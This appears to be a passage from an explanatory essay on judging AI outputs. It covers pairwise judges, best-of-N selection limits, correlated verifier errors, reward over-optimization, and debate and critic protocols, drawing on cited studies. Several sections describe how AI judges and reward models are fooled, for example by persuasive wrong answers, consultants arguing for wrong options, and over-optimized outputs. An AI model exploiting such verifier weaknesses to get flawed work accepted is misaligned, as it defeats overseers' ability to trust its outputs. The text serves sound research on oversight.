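Passing also usually requires getting everything important right, while winning only requires being better overall. If a deliverable has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model can meet most requirements on average and still almost never pass. It can win despite these failures because a professional's deliverable may also fail some requirements.

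In GDPval, OpenAI's researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work more rigorously, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with "egregious formatting errors" fell from 86% to 64%. This was an improvement, but most of the files still had errors that many employers wouldn't accept.

The tasks also differ. Patwardhan and colleagues put all the necessary context in the prompt and acknowledge that finding out what needs doing is often part of real work. The models Epoch tested had to gather much of that context themselves. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgment, such as designing informative experiments. They were about a year newer than the models in the first GDPval results, so weaker models can't explain the contrast.

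The *Remote Labor Index* also measures whether models finish paid work, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AI systems successfully completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, around the time Opus 4.1 was winning or tying almost half its GDPval comparisons. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 16.1%.

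Epoch's zero also calls for caution. The tasks come from one organization, and Epoch removes tasks that models have learned to do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing passed tasks keeps the pass rate low even as models improve. The standard also depends on the graders' judgment. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which describes a forerunner of the study, calls this approach "subjective AI evaluation". Graders' standards can drift, which is the problem that makes comparison attractive.

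### Letting the judge answer "no preference" or "both bad"

These two options carry different information, though they look similar on a form. "No preference" means the outputs are about equally good, so r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is close to 0. Two excellent memos and two terrible ones can both get this verdict, so c(x) remains unknown.

Letting judges answer "both bad" helps show whether the outputs are good enough, because that answer places both below the line for acceptable work. But the judge has to know where the line is, since the answer amounts to two separate yes-or-no judgments. A judge who doesn't think of a confound will accept a stroke memo that misses it, even if the form offers "both bad" as an option.

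Comparisons can still reduce the number of these harder judgments. Suppose a judge has correctly ranked 15 memos from best to worst. An expert first checks the eighth. If it is acceptable, so are the seven above it, and the expert next checks the middle one of the seven below. The expert can find the line between acceptable and unacceptable memos with four checks instead of 15. But if the ranking is wrong, unacceptable memos can end up above that line without the expert reading them.

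### Comparing everything with a fixed reference

A reference output, or *anchor*, fixes the scale if someone knows how good the reference is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that beats the reference with probability p has a quality of

r(x, y) = r(x, reference) + ln(p / (1 − p))

An output that wins 90% of the time is therefore about 2.2 units above the reference. If the reference is known to be acceptable, the output is too, as long as the judge's preferences track quality. If nobody has checked the reference, we still don't know whether the output is acceptable, because we don't know how good the reference is.

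An anchor also has to be close in quality to the outputs. One comparison gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about a difference in quality, where p is the probability that one side wins. That is 0.25 when the two sides are evenly matched and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. The comparisons in *QUEST* nearly always ended in "lose", so they gave its developers little to train on.

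In their final design, the judge sees both reports and gives each one a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted formula turns these into an overall score J between 0 and 1 for each report, and the candidate's result is

J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

A candidate that scores 0.72 against a reference that scores 0.80 gets about 0.474, and a candidate that equals the reference gets 0.5. The developers convert this result into one of five reward levels. A result of 0.5 or above earns the full reward, 0.474 earns half, and anything below 0.425 earns nothing. So a report that narrowly loses now earns more than one that loses badly. A candidate reaches the 0.425 cutoff when it scores about 74% as high as the reference.

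The developers' first method scored each report alone and put about half of them near the maximum. They suspect it failed because the judge had nothing to compare the reports with. That is plausible, but their final design both added a reference and replaced three possible marks per criterion with a scale from 0 to 10, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

The formula also doesn't measure overall quality. If the judge halves both scores in the example, to 0.36 and 0.40, the result is still 0.474. A reward of 1 therefore means "at least as good as the reference", which by default was a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier stage of training, the developers used the same scale to choose which open-ended reports to imitate. They kept those with a result of at least 0.475, which means the judge gave them at least about 90% of the reference's score. Whether those reports were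 good enough for a reader depends on how good Sonnet's reports were.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that can abstain will make fewer mistakes if it abstains in the right cases, but a judge that only compares can't easily recognize those cases. It can abstain when two outputs seem equally good. But in Case 3 of the table, it would prefer memo A to memo C with 88% confidence and would not abstain, even though both memos are unacceptable.

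*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) limits the judge's authority by requiring outside evidence. The researchers worked with fixed pools of short answers from a small model. One test set was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Their rule returns the most common answer in the pool by default. The judge's favorite can replace it only if the favorite appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer doesn't. If neither appears, the rule can return a newly derived answer that appears in the documents.

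On 30 held-out questions, the judge alone picked 3 correct answers, taking the most common answer gave 6, and the rule gave 8. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The differences were smaller on 300 other HotpotQA questions, where the judge alone was correct on 15.67%, the most common answer on 15.33%, and the rule on 17.33%.

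Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to limiting what the judge could overrule, but the experiments don't establish this. Of the eight replacements in the 30-question test, four were newly derived answers, which the judge alone could not have picked. On arithmetic problems, the rule got 58.2% right and the judge alone 56.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. There too, the rule relied on newly derived answers whenever they passed a check.

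The rule also doesn't abstain when it has no evidence for any answer. It returns the most common one instead, and 22 of the answers it returned in the 30-question test were wrong. Returning nothing when it lacks evidence would come closer to certifying the answers it does return. But an answer can appear in a document without answering the question, and a correct paraphrase fails the check for matching text. Essays and memos don't have a "most common answer", and a sentence that appears word for word in a study's abstract may still be a claim that the study can't support.

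### Choosing between two wrong answers

Training adds another problem because each comparison changes what the model will write next. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that when both answers are wrong, it isn't clear which one the judge should choose to make the model more truthful. Michael calls the question somewhat underexplored and expects it can be solved, though perhaps only with much more human feedback and compute.

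A toy calculation shows how a judge's choice between two wrong memos can make correct memos more or less likely. Suppose 70% of a model's stroke memos ignore the confound, 25% reject the study for an invented reason, and 5% correctly identify the confound. A judge compares a memo of the first kind with one of the second. The update multiplies the winning kind's share by 1.65, divides the losing kind's share by 1.65, and rescales all three shares to total 100%. If the memo that ignores the confound wins, the share of correct memos falls from 5% to 3.7%. If the memo with the invented objection wins, the share of correct memos rises to 5.6%.

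In this calculation, the effect depends only on how common each kind of wrong memo is, but in a real model, making one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. Rewarding the invented objection might teach the model to look for problems in studies, which would eventually lead it to the confound, or it might teach the model to reject every study. The judge would have to predict which will happen, and can't do that just from knowing which memo is better for a reader.

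### When a relative signal is enough

Training often doesn't need the missing constant. The *QUEST* developers sampled a group of reports for each task and adjusted every report's reward by the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training algorithm makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every reward in the group rises by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too, and the advantages don't change. So the constant that we can't learn from comparisons has no effect on this kind of training. The model can improve as long as better reports tend to get higher rewards than worse ones in the same group.

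This also explains why both of *QUEST*'s early scoring methods were poor training signals. If every report in a group gets the same reward, whether that is the maximum or 0, every advantage is 0 and the group is useless for training.

Reinforcement learning with the final scoring design substantially improved *QUEST*'s results on open-ended research tasks. But relative signals don't always work. The developers also tried *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of outputs labeled better and worse. It was unstable and didn't improve the reports. They suspect that long reports differ in too many ways for a single preference to be reliable, and that small differences in rubric scores often didn't reflect real differences in quality.

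A constant added to every reward in a group cancels out when the advantages are computed, so training doesn't require it, but the advantages also can't show whether the outputs are good enough. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. In both groups, the model learns to imitate the fourth report, even though the one in the first group may be terrible.

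Suppose that each new version of a model beats the previous one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each step then adds about 0.4 units of quality, and after ten steps the newest version would beat the original about 98% of the time. If the judge's preferences track quality, that is a large improvement. But if the original was five units below an acceptable standard, the newest version would still be almost one unit short.

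## How far can picking the best of many candidates go?

The success of best-of-N selection, such as keeping one of sixteen stroke memos, depends on two probabilities:

P(success) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(the judge picks a correct one, if there is one)

Researchers call the first probability *coverage*. If a model makes N independent attempts at a problem and each succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This approaches 1 as N grows, even when p is small. The second probability depends on the judge and can stay low however many candidates there are.

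The shortfall between coverage and success is called the *generation–verification gap*. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that with thousands of samples per problem on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to choose where to click on a screen. Always picking the best of eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points. Picking the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points, because the correct location often appeared only once or twice.

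### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives a formula for a judge that accepts or rejects each candidate and returns a random accepted one. The formula uses the solve rate p, the judge's true-accept rate t (the chance it accepts a correct candidate), and its false-accept rate f (the chance it accepts a wrong one).

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The judge accepts a candidate of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance that the judge accepts at least one of N candidates is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and whichever accepted candidate the judge returns is correct with probability a/s. So

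success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second part approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This limit is the *precision ceiling*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27, s = 0.41 and the ceiling is about 0.66.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.579 |
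| 10 | 0.972 | 0.655 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.659 |

After ten candidates, more sampling gains almost nothing, but a better judge would still help. Halving the false-accept rate to 0.1 raises the ceiling to 0.79. With only one candidate, using the judge hurts, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer when there is no other to return. Iyengar found the same thing with an AI judge of fixes for real software bugs. When an agent made one attempt per bug, filtering its fixes through the judge cut the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

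The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t))

So the judge's t and f affect the ceiling only through their ratio. A judge with t = 0.45 and f = 0.1 has the same ceiling as the one in the table but needs about twice as many candidates to get near it. Judges often reject many correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

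The ceiling also falls on harder problems. With the judge in the table and a p of 0.05, the ceiling is 0.19. A hundred candidates would include a correct one 99% of the time, but the judge would still pick a wrong one about four times out of five.

### Why the attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that the candidates for a given task, and the verdicts on them, are independent of one another. If some tasks are harder than others, the formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of attempts, averaged across MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

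Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar reports a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. Mixing the two raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

Independence can also fail within a task. If ten candidates are near-copies, a judge who accepts one will probably accept the others, and the formula doesn't account for this. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how often a checker's errors came together when a small model wrote eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics prompts. The correlation between errors on answers to the same prompt was 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated items into an equivalent number of independent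 ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

By this measure the eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin points out that differences in prompt difficulty could produce some of this correlation, so the result doesn't prove that verdicts are dependent once the prompt is fixed.

### What more judges add

Taking a majority vote among several judges is a good remedy for individual mistakes when those mistakes are independent, but judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar studied eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

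A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already believe. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. One judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it always accepts the persuasive ones and never the others. Suppose also that 40% of candidates are correct and that the judges all accept the same 90% of those. The ceiling then falls from 0.56 with one judge to 0.50 with the panel.

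Let T₁ and F₁ be the true- and false-accept rates with one call to a judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. The extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Extra calls do harm when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though the average ceiling and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased that of right ones. With 64 candidates, success rose by 4.8 points. A panel that helps on one subject may therefore not be worth paying for on another.

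*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people also disagreed with one another.

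Panels can still help when the number of effective votes is small. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations gave only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more correlated between models from the same family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from another developer should help more than adding another prompt for the same model.

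*Weaver*, a method for combining many unreliable judges, achieved a much larger gain. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks and collected verdicts from 33 judges and reward models. Weaver discards the least useful judges and turns the remaining judges' scores into yes-or-no votes. It then estimates each judge's accuracy from how often pairs of judges agree and from roughly what share of answers is correct, which it gets from a small labeled sample. It uses these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and returns the answer most likely to be correct.

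| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage with 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver assumes that judges' errors are independent given whether an answer is correct, which the evidence above contradicts. It may still succeed because its judges vary so much in quality that learning which ones to trust helps a lot. By contrast, Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, and weighting their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each added judge helped less than the last, partly because judges share biases on hard questions.

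Weaver's success also depends on the questions. Iyengar returned the answer with the highest Weaver score and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, but only about 43% on GPQA, where a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on the GPQA Diamond subset. The two analyses used different questions and versions of Llama, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer would need to test Weaver on a new subject before assuming it works there.

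### Requiring every check to pass

Some systems are stricter than a majority vote and return an answer only if it passes all k checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates what happens when some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. In the example below, half of the original answers are wrong, and each check accepts every correct answer and an average of 30% of wrong ones. The table gives the share of returned answers that are wrong. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong answer.

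| Checks | Wrong, if checks are independent | Wrong, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming the checks are independent underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Wrong answers that survive early checks are the most persuasive, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. These figures come from an assumed distribution, so real systems could do better or worse.

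If there are wrong answers that no check ever catches, reliability has a limit. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before any checking and b the share of wrong answers that always pass. However many checks there are, the share of returned answers that are correct can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the limit is 91%. Han calls errors that always get through *blind spots*. The estimate of b is the weak point, because a few repeated verdicts can't distinguish a blind spot from an error that gets through 95% of the time.

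When checks also reject some correct answers, adding more checks can make the result worse. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a single check helps. But some wrong answers pass almost every time, while hardly any correct ones do. After enough checks, nearly all the remaining answers are wrong.

Han proposes using checks that fail for different reasons, such as a model from another family, a program or an outside source of evidence. Looking up how the study assigned patients to the drug could catch the confound in the stroke memo, while ten more readings by the same model might all miss it.

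### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

A judge's false-accept rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In their wrong answers, weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

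In the formula, f rises from 0.32 to 0.83. Suppose the weaker model solves 30% of problems, the stronger one solves 60%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. Unlimited sampling would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 30% to about 55%, but the stronger one's only from 60% to 62%. *Variation in Verification* found a similar pattern in practice. On one group of mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 when GPT-4o filtered their answers.

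Iyengar found the same effect with programming tests. A fixed set of tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Reward models, which score answers, seem to show the effect for a simpler reason, which is that they give all of a stronger model's answers higher scores. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models passed a stronger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a weaker one's. When Iyengar adjusted the cutoff so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Shifting all of a model's scores up this way wouldn't affect a choice among its candidates, because their order would stay the same.

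*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also found that the most accurate of seven models tended to be among the hardest to verify, mostly because of their wrong answers. The raters were AI models, so people might find different answers convincing.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions step by step. They judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this is a low standard to beat, because if 70% of the steps are right, a judge who accepts every step is also right 70% of the time.

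### Choosing the highest score also chooses the judge's mistakes

Many systems score every candidate and return the one with the highest score. A score reflects both the candidate's quality and the judge's error about it. The winner among a thousand candidates will probably be good, but the judge will probably also overrate it. As the number of candidates grows, the search gets better at finding both good candidates and overrated ones, and the effect on quality depends on which improves faster. When more selection raises the score but lowers the quality, researchers call it *over-optimization*.

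Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens for problems with right and wrong answers. Selection succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores is then roughly

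μ + σ √(2 ln n)

For small n, the group with the higher mean tends to win. For large n, the square root keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread wins. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The two highest scores draw level at about

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2 (σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

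Suppose a judge's scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. At about 260 candidates, the best-scoring wrong answer can be expected to score as high as the best-scoring correct one. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 candidates, so a small change in the judge makes a large difference to how many candidates can safely be sampled.

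In the first of these cases, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 73% of the time. Accuracy on pairs shows whether going from one candidate to two will help, but not what will happen with a thousand. The result with a thousand depends on the judge's rarest and largest mistakes, which an ordinary test on pairs will hardly ever include.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as candidates were added. They propose estimating the score distributions of correct and wrong answers from the scores alone, and adding no more candidates once the top wrong answers are about to score as high as the top correct ones. This improved accuracy in the settings where it had fallen. The method assumes that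 the higher-scoring group is the correct one, so it would fail on problems where the reward model usually prefers the wrong answer.

The classic study of over-optimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They let a fixed reward model stand in for human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the result, true reward first rose in proportion to √K and then declined. K measures how far the optimization moves outputs away from what the model would normally write. For best-of-N selection,

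K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Going from 16 candidates to 8,192 raises K from 1.8 to 8.0, which only about doubles √K. So even before the decline begins, 512 times as much sampling gives roughly twice the improvement.

The 2023 study didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects this. Aouad and colleagues derive one. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

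√( min(ln M, K) )

More candidates can help when K is smaller than ln M. When ln M is smaller, the reward model has too little information to make use of them, and more selection risks over-optimization. Since K is close to ln N − 1 for large N, the number of candidates worth sampling should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best improvement grew very slowly with the amount of data, as predicted. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root. Their standard of true quality was again a large reward model, so the experiment wouldn't reveal any biases that people share with that model or have on their own.

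Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so it can only pick outputs the model could already have written. Training can push the model much further. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted existing candidates to imitate an idealized form of reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a model against the scores.

### When there is no correct answer

Nearly all these results come from tasks with a checkable answer. For these tasks, a developer can label a small sample, estimate p, t and f, and work out how many candidates to draw. Iyengar's planning method does this, and its best versions came within 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight. For stroke memos, this would require experts to grade dozens of memos on each of many questions.

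The experts would also need to agree on what counts as correct. Suppose 12 of 16 memos summarize the study accurately, three of those also explain the confound, and none estimates how much it matters. Coverage is complete for a reader who wants a summary and for a doctor who needs the confound explained to decide whether to trust the study, but zero for someone who needs the estimate. The judge's error rates and ceiling also depend on the standard. A relative measure such as Landesberg's recovery doesn't need a definition of "correct", but it can't show whether the chosen memo is good enough.

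Another difficulty is that the candidates may all approach the question in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had a distinct way of answering. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that much of the measured similarity is to be expected of any texts that answer the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether it amounts to a "hivemind".

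Even a moderate tendency for candidates to share failures could make coverage much lower than the average success rate suggests. Suppose a model mentions the relevant confound in 20% of its memos overall. If that were the chance on every question, at least one of 16 memos would mention it 97% of the time. But if the model mentions the confound 96% of the time on a fifth of the questions, where the problem is well known, and 1% of the time on the rest, the average is still 20%, while coverage with 16 memos is only about 32%.

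Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so a developer could ask for memos that take different approaches. But more variety doesn't guarantee that any of the memos will identify the confound.

Selection can do worse than picking at random if the judge shares the model's approach. The precision ceiling is lower than the solve rate whenever the judge accepts wrong candidates more often than right ones (f > t). Suppose 3 in 16 memos explain the confound. A judge who hasn't thought of the confound finds these memos hesitant and accepts 60% of them, but accepts 90% of the confident memos that miss it. With unlimited candidates, the judge's choice explains the confound 13% of the time, compared with 19% for a memo picked at random.

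## Does debate help a judge rule on an answer the model wrote itself?

In debate, another model is meant to point out problems the judge would otherwise overlook, such as the confound in the stroke memo. In experiments on code, logic puzzles and mathematics, debate helped some judges reject wrong answers but did not help other judges.

Most early debate experiments don't address this question, because the judge chose between two answers that the experimenters supplied and didn't have to rule on a single answer that a model wrote.

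### From two options to one answer

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, each agent writes its own answer. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about beaches and weather, because each agent picks the objection most likely to win. The method relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

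The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" was much simpler. A classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and letting two agents compete over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates between language models on nine two-option tasks, each with 128 questions. In one task, based on school mathematics problems, a model had written both of the solutions to choose from, but one was still guaranteed to be correct.

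The experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The consultant had to defend the wrong option half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

A real model would normally argue for the answer it believes, so the researchers also studied *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks its side, and *open debate*, in which one debater picks a side and the other has to oppose it. For both, they reused the existing conversations in which the model's assigned side matched the answer it would have given anyway, so the judges couldn't know that the model agreed with what it was arguing.

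In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the model had picked the wrong option, but somewhat worse at recognizing when it had picked the right one. These effects roughly canceled out on tasks without hidden text. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy because the model was usually right, so believing it usually led the judge to the correct answer.

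Elasky and colleagues went further with *proposer–critic debate*, in which one model, the *proposer*, writes an answer and another, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then rules the answer right or wrong.

| Protocol | Source of the answers | The judge decides | Is one answer sure to be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Each agent writes one | Which agent wins | No |
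| Debate with assigned sides | The experimenters supply two | Which option is right | Yes |
| Open debate | The experimenters supply two, and one debater picks | Which option is right | Yes |
| Proposer–critic debate | The proposer writes one | Whether it is right | No |

In the last format, the judge can't find the right answer by elimination or assume that half the answers are right. The critic is free to agree with a good answer, so it doesn't have to invent objections.

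### What the critic added

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. An answer counted as right if it passed hidden tests, for the programming problems, or exactly matched the correct grid, for the puzzles. They tested five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair as both proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer wrote an answer and then defended it without a critic.

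They measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*, which penalizes a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For the verdict "right", the F1 score is

F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m)

Here c is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, w is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and m is the number of right answers it rejects. The score for the verdict "wrong" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 60% accurate. Its F1 is 0.75 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

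The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
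| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on the first three pairs. On the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more on those two pairs, so a smaller benefit is possible.

Debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. On the three pairs that benefited, accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. For the larger Qwen pair, about 26 of every 100 answers were wrong. The judge accepted 16 of them after consultancy and about 9 after debate, while still accepting about 70 of the 74 right ones. Its false-accept rate fell from roughly 61% to 33%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from about 81% to 89%. Opus 4.5 improved by a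 similar amount but still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers after debate.

Hearing only the proposer's side made Opus 4.5 less likely to reject right answers but more likely to accept wrong ones. When it saw only the answer, it rejected a right answer in 21% of all cases and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. With the proposer's defense, these figures were 2.5% and 27.7%. After debate, they were 0.8% and 18.5%, so the critic removed most of the defense's harm while keeping its benefit.

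A commenter on the researchers' post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that macro-F1 could favor debate simply because judges accept fewer answers after hearing a critic. The researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses gets 50% on this measure however often it says "right". Debate still led by 13.1 to 14.3 points on the same three pairs, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't explain its lead.

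In June 2026 they added mathematics problems and reported that debate had helped in five of eight cases. One of the two new successes is doubtful. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy because the proposer's defense in consultancy lowered the judge's score.

### How one counterexample can settle the matter

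In the programming problem "Construct a tree", a program receives two numbers, n and s. It has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.

The smallest possible sum comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the sum is

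n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program printed "No" for small sums only if s was less than n, so it accepted some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, none of which could expose the mistake. It then made a table of the successful checks and accepted the program.

The critic objected that the minimum sum was 2n − 1. The judge derived this itself and then tried n = 3 and s = 3. The minimum for three nodes is 5, so the program should have printed "No", but it printed "Yes" and a tree whose sum was 5, and the judge rejected the program.

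A program is right only if it works on every valid input, and the judge can't check them all. One failure is enough to show that it is wrong, so by pointing to an input where the program fails, the critic replaced a judgment about the whole program with a short calculation. A critic who agrees that a program is right can't simplify the judge's task in this way.

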